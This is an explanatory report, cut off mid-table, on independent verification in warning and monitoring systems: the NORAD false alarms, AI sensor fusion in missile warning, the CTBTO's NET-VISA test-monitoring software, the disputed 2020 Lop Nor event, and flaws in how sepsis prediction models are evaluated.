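On 9 November 1979, command post displays showed a mass missile attack. Someone had fed simulated data into the live NORAD system by mistake. Officers checked with the sensor sites, which had detected no missiles. Planted tests, which a later section covers, carry the same risk unless their operators can reliably tell artificial events from real ones.

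Hart and Goldwater describe the next failure, on 3 June 1980, in much more detail. At about 2:26 a.m., SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC's staff called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. SAC sent its bomber crews to start their engines anyway. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and some time later a Pentagon command post's own display showed submarine-launched missiles.

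The false missiles came from a message that NORAD sent continuously to check that its lines to the other posts were working. It had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A failed chip in the equipment that assembled the messages was replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's own staff could not see this because they had no display of what their system was sending.

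Within minutes, all the command posts concluded that the data were wrong, because the direct feeds from the sensors showed no missiles, the displays did not follow any sequence a real attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different numbers.

If the chip had sent every post the same plausible number of missiles, the displays would have agreed with one another and might have appeared to show a real attack. Only the direct feeds would have exposed the fault.

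The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack. A Pentagon duty officer had called the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure that everyone knew there was no threat, but such a conference automatically put the command post on notice to take off.

NORAD then tried to find the fault by running its system in the same configuration as before. It reproduced the fault on the afternoon of 6 June. The false missiles reappeared on displays at SAC and the Pentagon, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

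Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way come close to nuclear war, because trained people had judged the data correctly at every step. The confusion that followed worried them more, and they asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack that arrived just after stray data. Their worry is fair, because the officers' success is good evidence that people can catch erratic faults when the direct feeds contradict them, but much weaker evidence that they can catch subtler ones.

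The main corrections were:

- NORAD added software that traces each message through its preparation to confirm that what goes out matches what came in. It also added error-detecting codes, which let the receiving end notice if a message has changed on the way.
- A new display showed NORAD's staff what they were sending to the other posts.
- The line-check message got a format of its own, with no missile numbers in it. An alarm would sound at NORAD if the system sent a real attack message.
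- Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's report with the data coming directly from the sensors before alerting the crews.
- NORAD opened a separate test facility with no electrical connection to the live system, so that engineers could try out changes without setting off alarms.

These changes dealt with the shared equipment or made it easier for people to compare its output with the original data, and none of them involved a better sensor.

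### The Soviet alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new warning satellites reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, could not check the warning against a second kind of sensor, because ground radars could not yet have detected missiles that far away. He reported a false alarm to his superiors. The satellite system had apparently misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket plumes.

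Petrov later said he doubted the warning mainly because he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, and because he did not fully trust the new system. These reasons were sensible, but they were not independent evidence of whether missiles had been launched, since they would have applied equally to a real attack with five missiles. Someone looking at the output of one sensor can add knowledge of the situation and a sense of what is plausible. In June 1980, the American officers could also see that the other sensors had found nothing.

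The case is often cited as a reason to keep humans involved, and it supports that, but it is one case, and another officer might have passed the alarm on. A country that wants to rely on the human check should give that person another source of information to check the alarm against.

### Rules in the 2011 instruction

Hayes analyses a 111-page instruction on missile warning from US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which oversees American nuclear forces. STRATCOM issued it on 26 September 2011, and the government released a redacted version in 2018. Newer rules may have replaced the instruction, but Hayes considers its main design principles as relevant now as in 2011.

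The instruction sets ratings for how much of a threat area each type of sensor covers. Coverage below 25% is red, 25% to 74.9% is yellow, and 75% or more is green, so a green rating can still leave up to a quarter of the area uncovered. The overall rating for strategic warning draws on both the infrared and the radar ratings, because dual phenomenology is possible only where both types of sensor have coverage.

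The rules for theatre warning, which protects American and allied forces overseas from shorter-range missiles, are stricter about satellite coverage. An area is rated green only if two satellites can view all of it from different angles. This helps to locate a missile and may expose a reflection visible from only one direction, but both satellites still rely on the same physical effect, heat. Each part of the theatre system also takes the worst of its ratings for sensors, processors and communications, so a broken communications link lowers the rating even if the satellite is working.

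If part of the theatre system changes status for more than two minutes, or its staff expect it to, the staff must immediately report the outage, its cause and when they expect it to end. Without these reports, users who receive no warning cannot tell whether there are no missiles or the sensors are not working.

The instruction also requires "two-action release" for theatre warnings in peacetime, which means an operator must take two separate actions to send a missile report, such as pressing the release button twice. This guards against accidental releases but does little against mistakes of judgement, because the same person takes both actions. In a crisis or war, the site commander may allow release with a single action.

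Theatre commanders accept more false reports in exchange for speed. Missiles may reach their troops within minutes, and taking shelter because of a false report does little harm. The instruction calls this "assured" warning, although only the speed of the report is assured, not its accuracy. For strategic warning, where a report could influence the use of nuclear weapons, it says there is "little room for error".

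Each approach suits the purpose of its warning. But the two systems share satellites and a main control station, so a fault in any of these could affect both. Hayes fears that a mistaken theatre report could spread to the strategic level within minutes.

Two control sites run in parallel, and the instruction provides for voice reporting if both fail. Other sensors detect nuclear explosions, so they can confirm an attack only after a weapon has gone off. According to the instruction, no setting of the system can eliminate anomalous reports. Hayes therefore finds it striking how often the instruction also requires "unambiguous" information, which real sensors seldom provide.

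### What AI fusion gains and what it can hide

Sensor fusion means combining data from several sensors into one assessment. A simple version multiplies odds. Suppose that, before any data arrive, the odds of an attack are one to a million. A faint infrared signal is 10,000 times as likely during an attack as at other times, and so is a faint radar track. Assuming that errors in the two are unrelated, the combined odds are

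10⁻⁶ × 10⁴ × 10⁴ = 100

or 100 to one in favour of an attack. Either signal alone would give odds of only one to 100. If each sensor had to be convincing by itself, both would stay silent and the system would miss the attack.

Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, add that sensor fusion can also reduce the effect of noise in any one sensor, keep a system working if one sensor fails, and speed up detection. By contrast, a rule that requires both kinds of sensor to detect an attack can never confirm one after an enemy has destroyed all the radars.

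The same calculation can also let one sensor overrule the other. Suppose the satellite software reports a pattern that it rates as a billion times as likely during an attack. The radars should have seen missiles by now but have found nothing, which is 100 times less likely during an attack than otherwise. The combined odds are

10⁻⁶ × 10⁹ × 10⁻² = 10

which is a 91% probability of attack. Dual phenomenology would have withheld confirmation. The arithmetic is correct, so everything depends on the figure of one billion, and no feasible amount of testing could establish it. If unusual sunlight produces the same pattern more often than the software assumes, and the true figure is 100,000, the probability of an attack is about 0.1%.

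China has built both infrared satellites and large radars, so it could require confirmation from both. But researchers linked to its military have published several designs in which machine learning merges data from different sensors into a single verdict. Richter and Tom's central argument is that such verdicts make it harder to trace a detection back to a particular type of sensor. An officer who sees only "91%", for example, cannot tell that the radars disagree. Under the time pressure of an apparent attack, operators may then accept a confident fused verdict in place of agreement between two separate systems.

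It is uncertain how closely this matches China's actual practice. The evidence is mostly technical papers and military writing, which show what researchers are interested in, not what rules officers follow. Richter and Tom say they cannot judge with high confidence whether China requires dual confirmation. Their more general point holds either way. Fusion software sits between the sensors and the people who have to decide, as NORAD's faulty chip did in 1980, and a fault in it would affect all the data that passes through.

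They also name some signs that would suggest China does keep the sensors separate, including "dual algorithms", with a separate AI assessment for each type of sensor, and officers using fused results only as advice. They offer these only as signs for analysts to look for, but together they would make a reasonable design. One program would assess only infrared data and another only radar data. Officers would see both assessments alongside the fused estimate, but could not treat the fused estimate as confirmation.

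This keeps most of the benefit of fusion, since a faint signal on both sensors would still raise the fused estimate and prompt people to look more closely. It would not guarantee independence, because two programs built from the same AI model or trained on the same simulated attacks might share a blind spot. A later section examines this problem.

Dual confirmation is also harder to achieve for cruise missiles and bombers, which give off much less heat than ballistic missiles and do not follow predictable paths. Planners may not have two good sources of data on them to keep separate.

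### AI in the American system

AI is already part of American missile warning. In September 2025 the US Space Force accepted a new version of FORGE, the ground system that processes data from warning satellites. *Space Force operationally accepts SciTec Forge missile warning ground system* (Oxford, 2025) quotes an executive at SciTec, the developer, as saying that FORGE uses AI and machine learning "throughout the stack" and that this is "dramatically increasing the sensitivity of the system". The article gives no false-alarm rate. SciTec also says it can now deliver improvements to the live system continuously, and each one will raise the question of whether the earlier test record still applies.

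The Pentagon wants to go further with fusion. According to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), its Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for software that combines radar, satellite imagery, live video and intelligence reports into alerts with confidence scores. The software should produce results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. The alerts could go to human analysts or feed automated processes. The project covers space and missile threats in general, and the article does not say that it would feed nuclear warning. The listed requirements cover speed, volume and accuracy, but do not include showing separately what each type of sensor found.

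Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes several ways AI could reduce false alarms. In 2024, the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. Other software could compare a suspected launch with known infrared signatures, or detect unusual readings that point to a faulty sensor.

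Better classification might have recognised the falling rocket body behind one of the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, but it would have made no difference to the simulated raid or the faulty chip, because the sensors were working properly in both cases. Software that looks for malfunctions would have had to monitor the messages between command posts as well as the sensors. The satellites' processing already compared infrared signatures in 1980, though AI may do it better. Agahi also warns that detecting a launch is easier than judging whether it is a threat, which depends on political and military context that the software may lack.

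American policy focuses on human control. In a March 2025 statement to the Senate, quoted in *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), General Anthony Cotton, then the head of STRATCOM, said that AI would help to speed up human decisions, but that a human would remain "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Congress had already made it policy, in section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a presidential decision requires positive human actions. In November 2024 China and the United States publicly agreed that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) calls this agreement a valuable first step, and reports that AI in nuclear operations is a low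 priority for the Pentagon compared with uses such as planning and intelligence analysis.

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* replaced the previous administration's memorandum on AI in national security and its guidance. That guidance had expressly barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from nuclear decisions. The new memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, orders standard methods for testing them, and gives the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. Its public text does not mention nuclear weapons, though a classified annex may. The memorandum does not repeal section 1638, which is part of an act of Congress.

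Cotton's word "informing" extends the promise of human involvement to the information that reaches the president, which includes early warning. But the promise does not specify what the human must be able to see. An officer who receives only a fused confidence score is in the loop but could not check the processed report against the sensors' own data, as SAC's staff did in June 1980, when the sensor data showed no missiles.

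## Nuclear-test monitoring: running a new system beside the old one

Unlike missile-warning crews, who have never had to identify a real nuclear attack, the people who watch for secret nuclear tests have had a few real cases, and tens of thousands of earthquakes a year to practise on. They used those earthquakes to compare a new AI system, NET-VISA, with the software it was meant to replace, and ran both on the same data for about eight years before approving the change. The comparison showed a good deal about how well the two systems handle earthquakes, but much less about how well they handle small nuclear explosions.

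### Four kinds of station

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It has not entered into force, because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. Its preparatory organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, already operates the monitoring network. According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 293 of the 321 planned stations were certified by the end of 2025.

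| Technology | Certified stations (planned) | What the stations record | What they cannot establish alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 155 (170) | Waves in the ground | Whether an explosion was nuclear |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 (11) | Sound in the oceans | Whether an explosion was nuclear |
| Infrasound | 54 (60) | Very low-pitched sound in the air | Whether an explosion was nuclear |
| Radionuclide | 73 (80) | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases | Exactly where and when an explosion happened |

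Seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations detect a release of energy and help locate it. Analysts can often tell an explosion from an earthquake by comparing the strengths of different seismic waves, but a large chemical explosion produces much the same waves as a nuclear one. Radioactive traces can show that an explosion was nuclear. However, the wind may take days to carry them to a station, and a well-sealed underground test may release none. Nuclear reactors and medical-isotope factories also emit radioactive xenon, one of the gases the stations measure, so analysts have to know the normal background level and use weather models to work out where a sample came from.

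Missile-warning operators use two kinds of evidence, known as dual phenomenology, to confirm an attack, but the CTBTO lists an event without waiting for a second kind. If it waited, it would leave out any underground test that leaked no gas.

### From signals to a list of events

Software at the data centre in Vienna compares the average strength of each station's signal over a short period with the average over a longer one. It records a detection when the ratio crosses a threshold. A single detection could be local noise, so a second program looks for detections at different stations whose timing fits a single source, and groups them into an event.

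For about two decades that second program was Global Association, written in the 1990s. It divides the Earth's surface into cells and checks which combinations of detections a source in each cell could explain. It produces lists of events one, four and six hours after the data arrive. Analysts review the last list, delete false events, correct others and add some that the program missed. The result is the Reviewed Event Bulletin, which goes to the treaty's member states.

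The automatic list needs a lot of correction. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues, 2026) uses data in which analysts rejected more than 58% of the automatic events, a positive predictive value of about 42%. One reason is that the old program considers only the stations that detected something. If distant stations supposedly picked up an event but a closer, more sensitive one recorded nothing, an analyst will suspect that the program has combined unrelated signals.

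The list also leaves out real events. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform* (Kitov, 2026) reports that about 60% of reviewed events began as entries on the list. Analysts find the others in different ways, including searching the recordings from scratch. This makes analysts a better backup than the person described earlier who looks only at alarms, but they don't search all the recordings systematically.

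### How NET-VISA works

The CTBTO and the University of California, Berkeley, began work on NET-VISA in 2009. It does the same job as Global Association, with the same detections as input, but it starts from a probability model with three main parts:

- Where events occur. The model uses a map of past earthquakes and adds a small, equal probability for every place on Earth, because a country could test a weapon where there are no earthquakes.
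- How signals travel. Standard travel times predict when a wave should reach each station, and past events show how far real measurements stray from the predictions.
- Which stations detect them. For each station, the model estimates the chance of detecting an event of a given size at a given distance, and how often the station produces false detections.

The parts combine by multiplying odds, as in the earlier sensor-fusion example. Suppose the odds of an event at a certain place and time are one to 10,000 before anyone looks at the data. Two stations record signals at the right moments, and each match is 200 times as likely if the event is real as it would be by chance. The odds become

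10⁻⁴ × 200 × 200 = 4

or four to one that the event is real. But a third station, which would have detected such an event 95% of the time, recorded nothing. Its silence is only about 0.05 times as likely if the event is real, so the odds fall to 4 × 0.05 = 0.2, or five to one against. Global Association would have ignored the third station.

NET-VISA applies this reasoning to whole sets of events, because each detection can belong to only one event. It cannot try every possible set, so it searches in steps. It proposes events from the detections, reassigns detections to whichever event explains them best, tries small random changes to each event's location, depth, time and size, and deletes events the evidence does not support. It repeats the reassignments and adjustments to improve the whole explanation.

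### Fewer misses, slightly more false events

*Machine Learning at the CTBTO* (Le Bras, Russell and colleagues, 2011) compared the two programs on a week of data from March 2009, using 832 events that analysts had accepted. Global Association missed about 253 of them and NET-VISA about 105, which is 58% fewer and in line with the reduction of around 60% that the developers usually quote. Most of the gain came from moderately small events. Sensitivity rose from 66.5% to 86.4% between magnitudes 3 and 4, and from 86.6% to 93.3% above magnitude 4.

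The result held up in live operation from July 2018 to July 2019. Global Association's list contained about 70% of the events in the reviewed bulletin and NET-VISA's contained 86%, so the share missed fell by more than half. The share of listed events that did not appear in the bulletin was similar, at 56% for Global Association and 53% for NET-VISA. But NET-VISA's list was about 16% longer, so it contained roughly 9% more of these unconfirmed events. The developers had accepted this tradeoff when they tuned the program, weighting a missed event ten times as heavily as a false one.

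NET-VISA also found events that the analysts had missed. In an early trial, two analysts rechecked three days of data that had already been reviewed. They examined 116 additional events from NET-VISA and judged 42 of them real. Only six had enough good detections to qualify for the official bulletin, so member states would not have seen most of the missed events anyway. At that rate, though, analysts would still miss hundreds of qualifying events a year.

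### The path to replacement

A program that did well on old recordings could still have failed in daily use, and the CTBTO moved to live operation in stages.

1. The developers tested NET-VISA on archived data, first for short periods and then for the whole of 2013. They also extended the model to hydroacoustic and infrasound detections. According to Le Bras, Arora and colleagues (2019), experts from member states took part in the offline tests.
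2. In July 2017, NET-VISA began producing its own list in parallel with the official one, at first from the primary seismic stations only. Two analysts used it experimentally.
3. From January 2018, all analysts used it, but only after they had finished reviewing the old program's list. They then saw just the events that NET-VISA had added.
4. In June 2018, the parallel list began to include hydroacoustic and infrasound data.
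5. By 2023, developers were testing a version that reproduced the full operational process. Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues (2023), in *Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring*, presented the results along with an analyst's review.
6. In 2025, the member states' technical working group agreed to make NET-VISA's list the starting point for the analysts' review.

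In early 2026 Kitov still described Global Association's list as the starting point, so the CTBTO may not have completed the switch by then.

This arrangement, called parallel running, let the CTBTO compare the two programs on the same detections while keeping the old list in case NET-VISA missed an event. Hospitals do something similar in silent trials, where a new alert system runs on real patients' data but staff do not see its output.

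Showing analysts only the extra events saved them from reviewing the same earthquake twice. It probably understated what NET-VISA could do, because when an analyst working through the old list noticed a missing event and added it by hand, it counted as the analyst's discovery even if NET-VISA had found it too. For years analysts used NET-VISA as a supplement, but the 2025 decision let them start from its list. Analysts who start from a different list may overlook different events, and comparing the parallel lists could not test for this. Le Bras and Russell's team had suggested a suitable test in 2011, in which two equally experienced analysts would work through the same few days of data, each starting from a different program's list. They thought a longer trial of this kind would be very costly.

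NET-VISA had shown its main advantage in 2011, but running it beside the old program for eight years exposed differences that don't show in a global average. In the eastern Mediterranean, NET-VISA listed 3,188 events over 15 months and the old program, Global Association, listed 1,478, a far bigger gap than elsewhere. Much of the difference seemed to come from one station on Crete, which NET-VISA used 5,050 times and Global Association 331 times. Analysts confirmed at least some of the extra events, but the developers wanted a separate study of the cause.

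The network also changes. The team's 2011 tests included another program that predicted which automatic events analysts would reject. It was right more than 80% of the time when its training data came from about the same period as the test. When the two were years apart, performance dropped by 25–30%, which the team attributed to changes in the network's stations. NET-VISA at first handled such changes by updating much of its model every week from the latest 60 days of reviewed events. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA to Incorporate Long Term* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that learns from five to ten years of data and then stays fixed for a year or more. The working group approved a version of this kind. A fixed program is easier to vouch for and should behave more consistently, but it may adapt more slowly when a station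 is added or breaks down.

### Scoring against an imperfect record

All the sensitivity figures above use the analysts' list as ground truth. It is the best global record available to the CTBTO, but it has two weaknesses. Analysts use the same stations as the programs, so an event too weak for those stations is missing from both sides and isn't counted as a miss. They also built the list largely by correcting Global Association's output. Le Bras and colleagues pointed out in 2011 that this probably biased the comparison in favour of the old program, which makes NET-VISA's better score more convincing.

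Once analysts start from NET-VISA's list, the bias will favor NET-VISA instead of the old program. NET-VISA also learns from events that analysts have accepted. If it tends to miss some kind of event and analysts don't add those events by hand, they will be missing from both its next training data and the scores. The CTBTO could limit this by keeping the old program running in the background and having analysts review a sample of days without any automatic list.

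Independent catalogues are a partial remedy. National and regional agencies have far denser networks in their own areas, so they record small earthquakes that the CTBTO's stations cannot. Le Bras and colleagues used four of these catalogues for the same week in 2009:

| Region | Events in the regional catalogue | In the analysts' list: matched (total) | In NET-VISA's list: matched (total) |
|---|---|---|---|
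| Continental US | 33 | 4 (4) | 7 (35) |
| Japan | 1,565 | 29 (29) | 33 (52) |
| Europe | 101 | 5 (10) | 11 (43) |
| Central Asia | 101 | 35 (74) | 50 (166) |

NET-VISA, with no human help, found 101 of the catalogued events, compared with 73 in the analysts' list. Its advantage therefore does not depend on the analysts' opinion of what was real. The table also shows that a sensitivity of 86% does not mean detecting 86% of all earthquakes. Both lists contained only a small fraction of the 1,565 earthquakes in Japan, most of them presumably too weak for a sparse global network to detect.

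The totals in the last column include 195 events that match nothing in the regional catalogues. Many are probably false, but the catalogues are incomplete too. In Central Asia, analysts had accepted 39 events that the regional catalogue lacked.

Earthquakes are only a substitute for the nuclear tests the network exists to detect. In January 2026 the CTBTO marked the longest period without a nuclear test since 1945. Since the treaty opened for signature, only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have tested, and North Korea's six tests are the only ones since 1998. The network detected all six. By the method used earlier for clean test records, this shows with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 39%. All six tests also took place at one site, so they are weak evidence of how well the network would detect tests elsewhere.

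Developers can learn more from a single test by looking at how strong the evidence for it was. They ran NET-VISA on recordings of North Korea's 2009 test, after training it only on earlier data. It linked the explosion to detections at 53 stations, while Global Association had used 39. This mattered because people had worried that a program trained on earthquakes would discount an event in a place that has few. For the 2013 test, NET-VISA gave the event a total score of 821.5, and the unusual location had lowered that score by only 12.7 points. A reduction of that size matters little when the signal is strong, but it might cause the program to miss a faint one, and a country trying to hide a test would aim for a faint signal.

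Engineers can also set off explosions whose time, place and size they know exactly. *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the US National Nuclear Security Administration detonated chemical explosives underground on 30 September 2026 to improve detection of small nuclear tests. The experiment imitated a nuclear test inside a large underground space, which muffles the signal, according to *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026). Engineers can use such an explosion to check the seismic part of the system against a known event, under conditions in which that part is likely to fail. The explosion produces no fission products, so it cannot test the radionuclide stations in the same way.

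### When the monitored state hosts the station

The network has stations in 89 countries, including some that other governments suspect of testing. China, for example, hosts several. A government that had tested a weapon would have a reason to alter the data from its own stations.

Digital signatures make it difficult to alter a station's data unnoticed. Equipment at the station uses a secret key to compute a code from each block of data, then sends the code with the block. The centre in Vienna checks the code with a matching public key, and the check fails if even one number has changed since the equipment signed the block. The host government can still read its station's data, but it would need the secret key to produce a valid code for altered data. Stations can also send status signals that show whether someone has opened the vault or an equipment housing.

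A signature shows that the data came from the station's equipment and that no one has changed them since. It cannot show that the sensor was measuring natural ground motion, because someone could shake the ground beside it or tamper with the cable between the sensor and the signing equipment. It also cannot make a host keep the station running. Staff in Vienna can see an outage, but it may not be deliberate. The communications network was available 96.6% of the time in 2025, against a target of 99.5%, and CTBTO attributes most of the shortfall to long power cuts and maintenance at certain sites. NET-VISA has to distinguish a station that is switched off from a working one that detected nothing, or an outage would count as evidence that no event occurred.

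The better protection is that seismic waves cross borders, because a government can interfere with its own stations but not easily with its neighbours'. This protection works well for a large explosion, which stations around the world will record. For a very small one, only the nearest stations may get a usable signal, and some of them may be in the country that carried out the test.

Outside evaluators who rely on an AI company's own activity logs face the same problem. If the logs were signed, evaluators could check that nobody had edited them afterwards, but not that the company had recorded everything.

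### The disputed event of June 2020

In February 2026 the US government accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon at its Lop Nor site on 22 June 2020. Floyd (2026), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, replied that the CTBTO's network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at that time, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this finding. He added that the network can detect nuclear explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

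American officials then said that a station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from the site, had recorded a signal of magnitude 2.75. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* also reports his claim that China had used decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground chamber so that less energy reaches the surrounding rock. China denied the whole accusation.

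In a second statement, Floyd (2026) confirmed that the network had picked up two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and he said the data were not enough to identify their cause with confidence. The two statements are compatible, but someone who read only the first could easily have concluded that the stations had recorded nothing.

Ben Dando, an outside expert at NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that monitors for nuclear tests, came to a similar view. He said in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) that the ratios of the seismic waves were consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from a single station, so it could have been natural, and he could neither confirm nor deny a test. The evidence supports his caution more than Yeaw's near-certainty. Better association software would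 have made little difference, because there were hardly any detections to associate.

A more sensitive method can find more events, but it does not necessarily show what caused them. Kitov searched three days of the network's data for the region for signals that closely resembled those of earlier events nearby. This produced 30 candidate events, 12 of them on 22 June, where the official bulletin had one. That one had a magnitude of 3.87, which Kitov considers too strong to be mistaken for a possible test. Most of the 30 occurred at times of day that suggest mining or other industry, and analysts would still have to review them. Kitov also estimates that the bulletin for this region is incomplete below about magnitude 4. Ground motion at magnitude 2.75 is roughly 18 times weaker than at magnitude 4.

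The 500-tonne threshold also applies only if nobody muffles the explosion. According to Kitov, chemical explosions in tunnel-like cavities have produced signals five to ten times weaker than normal. If signal strength were proportional to the size of the explosion, a tenfold reduction would raise the threshold to about 5,000 tonnes. Kitov thinks a cavity about 20 metres in radius could hide a test of around 1,000 tonnes from seismic stations, although radioactive gas might still escape through cracks and reveal the test.

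When the CTBTO reports no event consistent with a test, it rules out only tests above a certain size, and that size depends on how the test was carried out. The treaty provides for on-site inspections, which could help settle disputes about smaller explosions, but no one can request an inspection until the treaty enters into force.

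## Sepsis alerts in hospitals: how the method of testing changes the result

The same sepsis alert software can look excellent or close to useless depending on how hospitals test it. The record of who had sepsis depends partly on what clinicians ordered. This is similar to the problem the CTBTO had when it scored NET-VISA against a list of events that analysts had built from the same data. Hospitals also have to decide how to score a monitor that rates every patient several times an hour.

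### A score every 15 minutes

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It affects about 1.7 million American adults a year, and common signs such as fever and a fast heart rate also occur in other conditions, according to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics and fluids. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite research that links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality.

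Epic Systems makes the electronic health record software that many American hospitals use. Its Epic Sepsis Model uses data from a patient's record, including laboratory results, vital signs, nurses' assessments and medication, to compute a score from 0 to 100, usually every 15 minutes. A higher score means a higher risk of sepsis, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance. Each hospital chooses a threshold, and clinicians receive an alert to consider sepsis when a patient's score reaches it.

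Epic released version 1 of its sepsis prediction model in 2018. Version 2, released in 2022, uses a different statistical method and lets each hospital retrain the model on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 in August 2025. More than 100 organisations still used version 1, so that version's weaknesses still mattered.

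### The 2021 test of version 1

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 1 of the model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays (about 7%). At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%) and raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%).

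These figures give a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. A patient with an alert had a 12% chance of sepsis, compared with about 7% overall. Clinicians had already given many of the flagged patients antibiotics promptly. The model flagged only 183 sepsis patients who had not received prompt antibiotics, about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

The model's AUC was 0.63. AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. It also has a simpler meaning. Pick one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, both at random, and call their scores *S*₁ and *S*₀. Then

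AUC = P(*S*₁ > *S*₀) + ½ P(*S*₁ = *S*₀)

An AUC of 1 means the sepsis patient has the higher score in every pair, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The model's AUC of 0.63 means it ranked about 63% of pairs correctly. Because the AUC does not depend on the base rate, a model with a high AUC can still produce mostly false alarms. The AUC also summarizes performance across all thresholds, while a hospital uses only one or two.

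Epic had reported much better performance than the researchers found. The company responded, in a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that a higher threshold would reduce false positives and suit attending physicians and nurses. That is true, but a higher threshold could only have increased the share of sepsis cases missed, which was already 67%. Epic and the researchers had also defined sepsis differently. One of the researchers said in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

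### Alerts that follow the doctor's suspicion

A sepsis model can perform well in testing without giving clinicians new information. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, a test for lactate (a sign that tissues are short of oxygen) or antibiotics. The model uses these orders as inputs, and the patient's risk score rises. If the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis an hour later, the alert counts as a correct early prediction, although the doctor was already treating the patient. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer leaks into the model's inputs. Version 1 used antibiotics as one of its inputs.

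Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered by scoring version 1 on progressively earlier parts of the record for 77,582 stays at Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the stays.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
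| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any related test or treatment order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row includes scores from after sepsis had begun, which are useless as a warning. In the last row, the positive predictive value is about the same as the base rate, so an alert gave clinicians almost no information. The last row reflects the usual situation, because in 85% of the sepsis stays clinicians had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

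Leakage does not explain the whole drop between the last two rows, because the record also contains less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the AUC of Epic's model fell by 0.15. By that comparison, the lack of early data could account for more than half of the drop in Epic's AUC.

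The scoring may also have been slightly harsh. Kamran and colleagues used the highest score from each stay. Half the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours, whereas the median stay without sepsis lasted 86 hours, which gave the model many more chances to produce a high score. This could help explain why the AUC was slightly worse than chance.

Even with both allowances, version 1 was a poor second detector because it used clinicians' orders as an input, so it was not independent of the clinicians in the sense used earlier. The alert is least likely to sound when nobody suspects sepsis, which is when a hospital most needs it.

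### Version 2 at four health systems

The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues covered 227,091 hospital encounters, including emergency visits, at four American health systems. Each health system had tuned version 2 on its own past records. To compare the sites, the researchers found the threshold at which version 2 would catch 60% of the sepsis cases they counted at each one.

| Health system | Base rate | AUC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Sepsis cases left out |
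|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory, Georgia | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

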